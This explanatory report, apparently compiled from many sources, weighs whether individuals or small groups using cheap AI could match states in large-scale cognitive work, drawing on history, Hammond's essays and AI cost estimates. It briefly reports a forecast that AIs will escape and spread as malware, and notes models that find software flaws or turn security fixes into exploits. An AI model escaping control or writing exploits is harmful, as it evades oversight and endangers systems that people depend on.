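# Could individuals and small groups with AI rival states in large-scale cognitive work?

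## What would it mean for a small group to rival a state in cognitive work?

Cognitive work is work done by thinking, such as analysis, planning, research, programming, writing and administration. For most of modern history, only states and other large organisations could assign thousands of people to a single cognitive project, such as assessing a nation's taxes or breaking an enemy's ciphers. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of this work at prices individuals can afford. Some writers infer that a small group will be able to do what once took a ministry or a spy agency. A small group here means one person or at most a few dozen people, without a state's powers or a large company's resources. To "rival" a state could mean matching all the cognitive work its employees do, matching them at one job, or merely obstructing them. Evidence that a group can do one of these may not be evidence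 that it can do the others.

### Terms

Here, "intelligence" means the capacity to think, as it does in computer science. Governments use the word for secret information about an opponent, but this report calls the work of getting that information spying or codebreaking.

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on large amounts of data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with many steps and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. The difference matters for small groups because an agent can take on a whole job, while a model that only answers questions needs a person to ask each one.

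Compute is the computing power that AI uses. Training a model takes a great deal of it, mostly before anyone can use the model. Inference, which means running the trained model to do work, takes far less each time but continues for as long as people want work done. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, point out that a model can also give better answers when it uses more compute at inference on a single problem. Inference is therefore roughly like the working hours of a human staff, and whoever pays for more of it gets more or better thinking.

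A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. A developer that keeps such a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and cut them off. It has no such control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set in training) and run or alter the model themselves. In November 2025, open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A small group with the right hardware may therefore soon be able to run its own copy of a model as capable as those it can now use only through a developer.

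### How states came to organise thought

A ruler who wants ten thousand people to think about one problem has to pay them, train them, give them something to work on and combine their results. Modern states learned to do this over several centuries, and they relied on force from the start. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as the community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders, where others may use force only as far as the state permits. The threat of force lets the state collect taxes, which pay salaries. Weber traced the modern state to monarchs who took administration, armies and finance away from nobles who had held them in their own right. The officials who replaced the nobles owned none of the equipment of office and lived on a wage. Weber thought the fear of losing that wage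 and their honour ultimately bound them to the ruler.

Salaries let a state assemble many people, but bureaucracy made them able to work together on one subject for decades. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises Weber's model as a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound, impersonal, meritocratic and disciplined body of public servants. In the extract from Weber in Hurst's *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (2019), each office has fixed duties, and higher offices supervise lower ones. Business runs on written files. Officials have expert training, work full time and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. This suits collective thinking because fixed duties divide a problem too large for one person, and the files preserve what officials have learned after they retire. Weber regarded permanent offices of this kind as a historical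 exception. The rulers of the Mongol empire, for instance, conducted their most important business through companions and court servants whom they commissioned case by case.

Weber explains in the longer translation in *Theoretical Genealogies* that officials in a modern bureaucracy had to complete a prescribed course of training and pass special examinations before taking office. A state that wanted such officials needed schools and universities to train them. In the twentieth century, states also relied on those universities, and on their own laboratories, for scientific research.

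Trained officials also need information about the society they govern. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott uses the term "legibility" for the degree to which a society's people and activities appear in records that the state can read and act on. According to Scott, the premodern state knew little about its subjects' wealth, land, harvests or whereabouts, or even who they were, so its interventions were crude. To learn more, officials introduced standard weights and measures, land surveys, population registers and official languages.

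Scott gives a good example, surnames, in his lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. Neighbours knew which John was the miller, but a tax collector from elsewhere needed a surname to identify him. In 1427 Florence tried to record the names, wealth, landholdings and ages of its inhabitants. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, which roughly shows how far the administration reached. The census failed, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate.

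As Bullock and colleagues note, registers of births and deaths and compulsory financial reports do the same job now, and citizens still contest how much the state may know. Compulsion is important because a tax office can punish people who don't say what they earn, whereas a private researcher can only ask.

But more thinking does not fix bad records. Scott describes a French tax, in force from the 1790s until 1917, that assessed houses by counting their doors and windows. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for over a century. More assessors would have made the count more accurate without helping anyone.

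### One codebreaking centre and one bomb

Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War, used all of these powers on a single problem. Grey and Sturdy (2006), in *Historicising Knowledge-Intensive Organizations*, found that its personnel returns recorded around 200 staff in September 1939, 1,576 in March 1942 and 8,743 at the end of 1944. Others say 10,000. The count depends on who is included, since the armed services, the Foreign Office and the Post Office all supplied people. At the height of the war, operators were intercepting 5,000 messages a day. Staff had to decrypt and translate each message, then index it, because a single message seldom meant much until someone had compared it with thousands of others. By the end of the war the indexes held several million items.

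Few of these people were lone geniuses like those in the films. The historian Jon Agar calls the wartime agency an "industrialised bureaucracy", with a fine division of labour and machines at the bottlenecks. Smith (2014) discusses this account in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*, but thinks it makes the process sound too orderly, and finds that the agency mechanised haphazardly and mostly when a crisis forced it to. Cryptanalysts and translators also kept much of their old collegiate freedom, while the machine operators worked as if in a factory.

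The best-known of the machines was the Bombe, which helped to find the settings of the German Enigma cipher. The Bombe project began in 1940 with three people in a 15-by-12-foot space, according to *historical background*, an edited version of a top-secret report from the end of the war. When the war in Europe ended, the project had 211 machines and 1,939 people. Mechanising this mental work greatly increased the number of people it employed.

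The state could also call up those people, which no private employer could have done. About three-quarters of the staff in 1945 were women, few of them older than 24, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park*. One of them, Hilary Pownall, recalled that the government called up all girls aged seventeen and a half in the autumn of 1943. An official at the Labour Exchange suggested the Foreign Office, and within a month she was on her way to Bletchley.

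The American atomic bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, was even larger. At its peak it employed 130,000 workers, and by the end of the war it had spent $2.2 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of well over 600,000 participants, but that includes janitors, construction workers and security guards. These headcounts overstate the amount of cognitive work involved. Even Bletchley Park, which produced only information, needed 115 drivers and served more than 30,000 meals a week. AI that does only cognitive work might replace many of the clerks and some of the scientists, but a bomb programme would still need factories.

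### Why "monopoly" is inexact

States have never had a monopoly on large-scale thought, and Weber's definition of the state gives it a monopoly only on legitimate force. He found bureaucracy in churches, political parties and private firms as well as in governments, and held that its character was the same whether its authority was called public or private. Grey and Sturdy discuss a study that treats early medieval Irish monasteries as knowledge organisations, with specialists who worked in teams and shared what they knew across a scattered network. Two private manufacturers, the British Tabulating Machine Company and the National Cash Register Company in the United States, mass-produced the Bombes. Scott considers large companies at least as ruthless as states in simplifying the world to manage it, except that a company's simplifications must be profitable.

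All these bodies have done their cognitive work under laws enforced by a state, or at least under some ruler's protection. Courts and police protect a company's patents, contracts and laboratories. The company can buy labour and information, or persuade people to provide them, but it cannot conscript or tax. A government can also forbid the company's research or demand its files. The state's advantage therefore comes from both its size and its legal power. Cheap AI might give a small group the equivalent of a large staff, but it would not by itself give the group authority over anyone.

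States have never owned the minds they employ. Grace (2026), in *AI*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, observes that until recently useful cognitive labour came only from human brains, so every person has had a "birthright of one brain's worth of thinking". People sell much of that thinking to make a living, and the chief executive of a large company may indirectly control a million times as much of it as any one person has. But employees keep some for themselves, partly because it is hard to sell all of it, and use it to learn about the world, to bargain and to work out where their political interests lie.

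Large projects have therefore needed the cooperation of many people who could withhold it. Weber argued that all organised rule depends on obedience. The staff must accept the ruler's claim to authority, or at least want the pay and honours, and the population must mostly do as it is told. Conscription only partly removes the need for consent, since an overseer can see whether a man is digging but not whether he is thinking. This dependence on citizens has been one of the restraints on states. AI weakens it because anyone who can pay for inference can get cognitive work done without persuading people to do it. Bullock and colleagues warn that widespread private use of AI could overwhelm the state's authority, while official use could greatly expand the state's powers of surveillance and control.

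### Three senses of "rival"

The strongest sense is overall parity, in which a small group matches a state's total output of cognitive work. To match Britain in 1944, a group would have had to do all of Bletchley Park's work while also planning the invasion of France, administering food rationing, assessing taxes and running the government's laboratories. Output here means finished work of comparable quality, so unreliable reports would not count, however many AI agents produced them.

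Single-task parity requires much less, because the group only has to match a state at one job, such as breaking a cipher or tracing a person. For example, someone who could recover Enigma settings as fast as the Bombe project's 1,939 people and 211 machines would match the project at that job. They would not match Bletchley Park as a whole, because the settings are useless without messages to read, and interception alone took many hundreds of skilled operators. Whether a group has reached parity therefore depends heavily on how the task is defined. It also depends on the date of the comparison. A hobbyist who does on a modern computer what Britain did in 1944 has rivalled the Britain of 1944, but to rival a state today, they would have to compete with codebreaking agencies that also have modern computers.

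Disruption, the weakest sense of rivalling a state, means defeating or damaging the state's aims without matching its output. Bletchley Park was very vulnerable to this. If a single clerk had convinced the Germans that Britain was reading Enigma, they could have changed their ciphers and wasted the work of thousands. The managers knew this and divided the work so strictly that, as Grey and Sturdy report, the great majority of staff did not know what secret they were keeping. Today, a few people might use AI agents to find a flaw in a tax office's software and shut the office down for a week, without knowing how to assess taxes. Leaks and sabotage are much older than computers, so a case of disruption is evidence about the power of AI only if the group would probably have failed without it.

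## Why might cheap AI end the state's advantage?

States came to dominate large-scale cognitive work because they could pay for it, recruit or conscript the people who could do it, and enforce the laws under which everyone else worked. The argument that AI will end this advantage removes these supports one at a time. Different writers stress different parts of it, but put together it runs roughly like this:

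1. AI makes cognitive work cheap.
2. The price falls for everyone, and not only for governments and large companies.
3. AI does the work of scarce experts, so a small group no longer has to recruit them.
4. AI agents do the work of large staffs, so the group no longer has to employ and manage those either.
5. States cannot police what people do with these abilities.
6. Therefore the state loses its advantage.

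How much of this has to be true depends on what "rival" means.

| Premise | Overall parity | Single-task parity | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work becomes cheap | Needed for everything a state does | Needed for the one task | Needed for the attack |
| The price falls for everyone | The group must afford a state's worth of work | The group must afford the task | The group must afford the attack |
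| AI replaces experts | Needed in every field | Needed if the task takes experts | Needed if the attack takes experts |
| Agents replace large staffs | Needed | Needed if the task takes a large staff | Seldom needed |
| States cannot police the result | Needed permanently | Needed if the state objects to the task | Needed until the damage is done |

A group may need only one capable model and a few weeks of going unnoticed to shut a tax office for a week, but it could match the state as a whole only if every premise held, and continued to hold, in every field of government.

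Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because states can buy cheap AI too. For it to follow, AI would also have to help small groups more than it helps states.

### X-ray glasses and transaction costs

The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by the economist Samuel Hammond, is one of the fullest statements of the argument. ("Leviathan" is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a ruler strong enough to keep the peace.) Hammond imagines that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes, even in old photographs. Society could respond in three ways. People could change their norms and get used to nudity. They could protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the state could ban the glasses, inspect people's eyewear and punish offenders. Hammond doesn't expect everyone to agree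 not to look, because each person gains by wearing the glasses whatever others do.

He thinks AI is already close to this. It can recognise people by their walk, work out what someone typed from the sound of the keys, and locate people in a room by how they disturb WiFi signals. Watching a person used to take a team of officers, so anyone who could do it alone would have reached single-task parity with the state.

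But the thought experiment assumes much of what needs to be proved. The glasses are cheap, everyone has them, and they are almost impossible to detect. They also work equally well for every wearer, whereas an AI model can give better answers to someone who pays for more inference. If spending more on the glasses let the wearer see further, the government would probably see furthest because it could spend the most.

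Hammond's second essay gives an economic reason to expect states to shrink, based on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding someone to deal with, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their word. The economist Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why companies exist. When contractors are hard to monitor, hiring employees and giving them orders is often cheaper. Hammond explains much of government in the same way. A factory could in principle negotiate with all its neighbours over its smoke, but it is easier for a state to tax the smoke. If AI agents could search, bargain and monitor for almost nothing, people might settle many such matters without a state.

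One of Hammond's examples is ride-hailing. Cities used to regulate taxis through licences. Then Uber and Lyft matched drivers with passengers through phone apps and used ratings to maintain quality, and in New York City the taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. This shows private rules displacing public ones, but two large companies write those rules, not the drivers or passengers.

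Coase's theory does not imply that large organisations will shrink, either. Cheap monitoring helps strangers deal with one another, but it also helps a head office control its staff. Hammond himself cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, so the economists could estimate the effect of being able to monitor distant officials. They found that this ability was an important cause of the bureaucracy's growth.

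Hammond still expects a "net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society", because private organisations adopt AI sooner and face fewer legal restraints. If AI made lie detection almost perfect, an American suspect could refuse the test under the Fifth Amendment, while an employer could secretly run it on a recording of someone's face. But the rest of society includes the largest companies, so even if the government weakened, a small group could still be no match for the organisations that replaced it.

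### The narrow corridor

Hammond doesn't welcome a weak state. He used to be an anarchist, but changed his mind partly because he came to think that individual rights depend on a government strong enough to uphold them. He borrows Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. The corridor lies between the despotic Leviathan, a state that society cannot restrain, and the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, an orderly federation that gives its 26 cantons a great deal of autonomy, with Afghanistan, where clan loyalties and hills that sheltered insurgents kept the state weak. The Taliban gained support there by offering a harsher kind of order.

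Bullock, Hammond and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as nine in ten skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A society stays in the corridor only while state and society adapt to each other, and new technology can strengthen one too quickly for the other to respond. If AGI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than in government, they argue, the result could be an absent Leviathan.

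Bullock and colleagues describe several ways AI could end the state's advantage. New organisations might coordinate hundreds or thousands of AI agents and outcompete the old hierarchies. People might use AI to invent false identities or financial arrangements too intricate for officials to follow. Billions of agents, each acting for its user, might do more than any state could record. All of these would make society less legible to the state and therefore harder to tax. Officials would have AI too, so Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race over legibility, but they do not say who would win. They point out that electronic payments have made economies easier for states to monitor, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new ways to hide.

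An absent Leviathan could arise without any small group matching the state. Ten million people could ruin a tax office by each hiding a little income, though none of them could do its work alone. Hammond makes a similar point in an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, where he says that society's combined computing power could overwhelm the state's. Such disruption by a whole population is a serious danger to governments, but whether one person or a few dozen people could rival the state is a separate question.

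Hammond thinks AI is spreading faster outside government than inside it. He says most of the congressional offices he talks to use ChatGPT regularly, in violation of their own guidelines, and that a friend at the Department of Health and Human Services found that its staff could not share files because they were on different systems. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted on the findings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so, a problem that cheap AI would not have solved.

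These cases come from ordinary offices, and some parts of government adopt technology faster than others. The American government's 2023 inventory already listed more than 1,000 uses of AI. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes AI as increasingly part of military applications. Someone who wants to break ciphers or trace people would be competing with the state's best-equipped agencies, and a congressional office's slowness is weak evidence of how quickly those agencies adopt AI.

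### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose ten people set out to match the 1,939 who worked on Britain's Bombe project, and that output depends only on the number of people. The project starts with a lead of about 194 to 1. If AI makes everybody ten times as productive, the ten can do the work of 100 people and the project can do the work of 19,390. The ratio is unchanged, but the gap has grown from the work of 1,929 people to the work of 19,290. To catch up, the ten would need AI to multiply their productivity by about 194 times as much as it multiplies the project's.

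The interview with Hammond shows how easy it is to confuse absolute and relative gains. He says that AI will give individuals the power of a CIA or Mossad agent. That would be an enormous absolute gain for most people, but they would still have less power than the CIA, which would have the same AI as well as its other agents, its files and its legal powers. In the same answer, Hammond says that AI strengthens state and society simultaneously, which leaves open who gains more.

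Still, small groups might gain more from AI than states do. A government that takes ten years to buy software gets little from AI in the meantime. Some tasks also have a point beyond which more work adds nothing. Once a codebreaker has found the day's Enigma settings, for example, a larger team can't improve on the result. If AI lets a small group reach that point, the group matches the state at that task, however many analysts the state employs. Translating a document or checking a proof may be like this.

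Contests have no such ceiling, because the other side improves too. Codebreakers face people who design codes, and a person who uses AI to hide money faces a tax office that uses AI to look for it. Success depends on how each side compares with the other, so extra spending can keep making a difference.

Whether attackers can disrupt a state depends mainly on how their attack compares with the defence it meets. A government with a million times their resources is still exposed if it has not fixed the particular flaw they found. So AI that makes attackers more capable may be enough for those who move first, even if the state remains far ahead overall. Their opportunity may be brief, since the state can use the same AI to find and repair the flaw.

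### What followed the printing press

Hammond assumes that widespread access to powerful AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press. His main example is the English Civil War, which began in 1642. The press was then two centuries old, but by Hammond's account printed output was only just beginning to grow rapidly. Print made people aware of how differently their neighbours thought, and helped religious dissenters find allies and organise against the Church. Meanwhile, Parliament was contesting the Crown's authority. The conflict ended in mass violence and the execution of the king.

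Press controls collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court of Star Chamber, which had enforced them. Hammond dates the collapse to 1643, but by then Parliament was already trying to bring licensing back.

The longer history gives even less reason to expect states to wither. By Hammond's own account, the fragmented kingdoms and principalities of Europe responded to the upheaval by consolidating. They built armies, professionalised tax collection and threatened their neighbours, who then had to build armies too. Decades of war followed before the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, when states recognised one another's borders. Although printing may have helped to bring down a king, the governments that followed were stronger than his. Bullock and colleagues add that printing helped governments to centralise by making administrative records easier to keep.

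Hammond accepts this, and his reason for giving up anarchism depends on it. He argues that small independent jurisdictions would either fall to stronger neighbours or merge with them, until the world had centralised governments again. He thinks AI might prevent this by making private order cheap enough to work. His argument therefore requires AI to cause upheaval as printing did, but with a different outcome.

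AI differs from the printing press in ways that both strengthen and weaken the case that it will end the state's advantage. A press only copied what people had written, whereas AI can also do some of the thinking, which could make it more disruptive. But printers owned their presses, while people who use frontier models usually rent them from developers that can cut them off. Windows on Theory compares today's large, expensive AI systems with the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Computers became tools for individuals only after hobbyists in the 1970s found ways to make small, cheap ones. AI may follow the same path, but the history of the printing press is not evidence that it will.

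A single revolution is weak evidence in any case, especially one that began two hundred years after its supposed cause. Hammond also draws a more recent parallel with the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, in which people used the internet to organise against their governments. The internet helped to bring down some weak states, but the leaders of China, a strong state, studied the revolts and invested more heavily in online surveillance and control.

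### Earlier predictions that the state would wither

The argument is older than modern AI. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the American financier James Dale Davidson and the former *Times* editor William Rees-Mogg predicted that the internet would free talented people from the nation-state. Open Forum's *The rise of the 'sovereign individual'* explains their theory that history depends on the costs and rewards of using violence. A state can tax wealth that it can seize, and they thought seizing wealth would become almost impossible once people could encrypt their money and keep it in cyberspace. Campbell (2018), in *The most important book you have never heard of*, quotes the book's prediction that governments would lose 50 to 70 percent of their capacity to tax as taxpayers escaped.

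The economist Glen Weyl (2022), in *Sovereign Nonsense*, found that governments' share of national income had hardly changed, in the United States or in rich countries generally. Taxes and transfers reduced inequality about as much as they had in 2005. Belgium, Canada and Italy had not broken up, contrary to the book's predictions. Digital currencies did arrive, but blockchain transactions came to between $1 billion and $15 billion a day, compared with roughly $1 trillion for foreign exchange in dollars alone. Most of these currencies were not linked to gold, as the book had expected them to be. Weyl intensely dislikes the book's politics, but none of these figures depends on that.

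According to *The march of the sovereign individuals* (Rhodes, 2021), the book's authors also wrote that by 2025 it would be evident that a "superstate" could not work, and that China, the United States and the European Union would be close to collapse or would have become voluntary associations. All three still existed in late 2026. Britain had left the European Union, but those who campaigned to leave had appealed to the nation-state, which the book regarded as dying. Rhodes does credit the authors with foreseeing a nationalist backlash.

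The book was wrong mainly about policing. Encryption can hide a payment, but most people still live in one country, own property there and work for employers who report their wages. States kept control over those people and learned to use the technology themselves. Even Peter Thiel, the investor who wrote the preface to the 2020 edition, admits that the most dramatic predictions have not yet come true, although he thinks the underlying trends continue. Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, report that in the same preface he calls AI centralising and friendly to the state, and places his hopes for individual freedom in cryptocurrency instead.

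Later security writers worried more about attacks than about tax, and some called the people they feared "super-empowered individuals". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Cyberpower and International Security* (2012) suggested that digital networks were giving social movements a potential strategic importance that non-state actors had not had since 1648. In *The Structure of the Cyber Military Revolution*, Rosenzweig (2014) thought that even individuals could compete with states in cyberspace on almost equal terms. But one of his two candidates for America's worst cyber failure of the previous ten years was spying by the Chinese government. World Politics Review's *Evolutions in Asymmetric Cyberpower* agreed that cyberspace would always give individuals some advantages, but judged that governments were regaining the upper hand.

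These writers had a stronger case than Davidson and Rees-Mogg, because they needed only disruption to be possible. Nineteen men showed that it was when they killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. The attack did terrible damage to the American state but left it with more power over its citizens. The government responded by passing the Patriot Act and paying for new forms of surveillance, many of which, as Hammond points out, are still in place.

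### Hammond's timeline so far

In his third essay, Hammond gives a timeline for his prediction, assuming that the American government hardly changes. Between 2024 and 2027, machines will come to produce most of what is on the internet, companies will automate paperwork and compliance, and science will begin to accelerate. Several AIs will leak out and spread as malware, and governments will rush to nationalise computing infrastructure. By 2029, it will be possible to build AI that is indistinguishable from humans on most tasks. Between 2032 and 2035, as few as three people will be able to create a company worth billions of dollars by organising teams of AIs. After 2040, some individuals will be as powerful as today's large corporations, and large corporations will be as powerful as today's nation-states.

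By late 2026 only the earliest steps were due, and they had another year to run. Companies have taken up AI. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 750 management consultants, in which those using AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average and improved the quality of their work by over 40%. Science has accelerated at least in mathematics, where AI has far surpassed the silver-medal standard that Bullock and colleagues reported at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also describe an AI agent that found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. Finding such flaws is one of the skills Hammond's malware would need.

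The prediction that states would nationalise computing looks less accurate. States are competing hard for compute, but Hammond himself describes them doing so through American export controls on advanced chips and a Chinese investment programme worth a trillion yuan, rather than nationalisation. Private companies still own most of the leading systems.

Hammond expected one of the later steps, government dependence on companies such as the data-analysis software maker Palantir, to come between 2036 and 2039, but it seems to have come early. Gane and Burrows report that Palantir already has a contract with Britain's National Health Service, initially worth £330 million, and a $30 million contract to build an AI platform for American immigration enforcement. These contracts make the state more dependent on a private company, as Hammond predicted, but they also give the state new abilities, and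 it is hard to see how they help a small group.

Hammond expected the gap between open-weight and proprietary models to widen by about 2030. It had not widened by late 2025, when the best open-weight models were less than a year behind. If the gap stays this narrow, small groups will have better AI than he assumed.

The steps about the power of individuals do not begin until 2032, and accurate predictions in the earlier steps are weak evidence for the later ones. Someone who expected AI to benefit mainly governments and large companies would also have predicted that businesses would adopt it and science would speed up. Hammond's last step is also more modest than it sounds, because it compares today's corporations with the individuals of the 2040s. By then, on his account, corporations have grown too, and the remaining strong states are using AI to conquer their failed neighbours.

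## How much AI labour can a small group buy compared with a state?

At 2026 prices, a small group with $1 million can buy roughly as much AI work as a hundred people could do in a year, provided AI can do the work. Very few small groups could ever have hired that many people. But a state pays similar prices out of a far larger budget, so cheap AI does not by itself narrow the gap between them. The group has the best chance of rivalling a state at tasks that need only a limited amount of work. It also needs a model good enough for those tasks. It can usually rent one as soon as a developer releases it, or download a comparable one within a year.

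### The price of an hour's work

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. Comparing this price with a wage requires knowing how many tokens a model uses to do an hour of human work. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated this using software tasks from the tests of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On a task that takes a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens. A software engineer would have earned $50 to $100 for the same work.

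A human-equivalent hour is the amount of AI work that replaces an hour of a person's work. The estimate applies only to tasks that the model can do, and it leaves out the wages of anyone who checks the results. Even the best models cannot yet take over a whole job. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI's staff tried six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from their own work, and that none met the standard the staff set for an employee.

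Figures in two Epoch AI publications imply a more recent price of very roughly $10 to $90 for each hour that an agent runs. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that developers would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the chips made from 2025 to 2027 ran the most capable models for paying customers at current prices. According to *Economic impact of AI*, all the chips together could run 33 million to 171 million agents using these models at once. The hourly price is the revenue divided by a fifth of those agents' annual hours.

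That is not far from a skilled person's wage, but an agent can work much faster than a person. An agent that cost $50 an hour and worked ten times as fast would cost $5 per human-equivalent hour, within the 2025 range. Less capable models cost far less. Li and Bye calculate that the same chips could run 11 to 58 times as many agents, about 1.9 billion, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model.

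Prices fall fastest for buyers who don't need the newest model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI) in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could correctly answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price of a given score fell by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because developers can charge extra until competitors catch up. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses task costs from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, finds that a given level of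 performance cost about one-thirtieth as much as it had a year earlier.

Many buyers do not see savings like these. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compiled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices, adjusted for quality, roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of a token fell. Zhu's results may differ from Roodman and Bye's partly because Roodman and Bye looked only for the cheapest models, while most of the models in Zhu's data are not the cheapest at anything. Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on which benchmarks are used to measure quality. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimated annual fall by two-thirds. A group can probably save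 a great deal if it shops around and accepts last year's performance, but it may save nothing if it always wants the newest model.

### Three budgets

Suppose AI labour equivalent to an hour of human work costs $5, and a full-time worker works 2,000 hours a year. Each $10,000 in a buyer's budget then buys the equivalent of one full-time worker for a year.

| Budget | Hours at $5 | Equivalent full-time workers for a year | Hours if the price falls to $0.50 |
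|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (one person's savings) | 2,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| $1 million (a well-funded small group) | 200,000 | 100 | 2 million |
| $10 billion (a large state programme) | 2 billion | 1 million | 20 billion |

At a human wage of $75 an hour, the small group could hire fewer than seven people for the year, and the state about 67,000. With AI, each gets 15 times as much work for the same money. The state still gets 10,000 times as many hours as the group, and a price cut does not change that ratio, because it increases the hours every budget buys by the same factor.

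The cut in the hourly price matters a great deal in absolute terms. A year of work from a 1,939-person office, the size of the Bombe project, would cost about $290 million at $75 an hour, $19 million at $5 and $1.9 million at $0.50. A rich individual could afford it at the lowest price.

These calculations leave out the human time needed to direct the agents, which a small group may run short of before it runs out of money. They also assume everyone pays the same price, though large customers can often negotiate discounts. A budget of $10 billion is not extreme, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

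### When a bigger budget buys little more

The table counts hours, but doubling the hours seldom doubles the useful work. Researchers on the same problem duplicate one another's efforts, some steps have to wait for others, and people usually try the most promising ideas first. AI agents face the same difficulties. Epoch AI warns that even with millions of automated AI researchers, progress may be limited by how well anyone can divide up the work and combine the results.

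Suppose, for illustration, that output grows as the square root of the number of hours (an exponent of 0.5). The state with $10 billion has 10,000 times as many hours as the group with $1 million, but it would produce only 100 times as much. With an exponent of 0.8 it would produce about 1,600 times as much, and with an exponent of 0.3 about 16 times as much. The true exponent surely varies from task to task.

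Diminishing returns make the gap in output smaller than the gap in budgets, but cheaper AI does not shrink it any further. With an exponent of 0.5, a tenfold price cut multiplies both sides' output by about 3.2, so the state still produces 100 times as much. The state could also divide its $10 billion among 10,000 projects of $1 million each instead of putting it all into one. The group would then match the state on one project while the state did 9,999 others. Diminishing returns therefore make it much easier for the group to match the state on a single task, but do little to help it match the state's total output.

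Falling AI prices help small groups most on tasks that need a fixed amount of work. Suppose that proving a certain theorem takes 1 million human-equivalent hours. At $5 an hour, the proof costs $5 million, which the state can afford and the group cannot. If the price falls to $0.50 an hour, the proof costs $500,000 and both can afford it. The state may finish sooner by running more agents at once, but the group ends up with the same proof. The price cut helps the group more because the state could already afford the proof.

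Writing an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to attack a computer, can be a task of this kind. The Firefox browser's developers publish security fixes before users receive them, so an attacker can study a fix to identify the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone with $10,000 could have paid for all six. A state with a million times as much money could search much more software for flaws, but would gain little by spending more on those six exploits once they worked.

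### Chips and the companies that own them

Money can buy AI labour only if there are enough chips to run it. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million "digital workers". It calculated that OpenAI's models produced around 19 trillion tokens a day, then converted tokens into workers in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a person's daily work, which implies only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true number lay between 400,000 and around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The digital workers could do only the tasks that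 AI could already do, so they could not have replaced 7 million employees.

Emberson finds that the world's computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). According to Li, the capacity to run agents recently grew even faster, 4.6-fold in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Li and Bye estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027, running the most capable models day and night, could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

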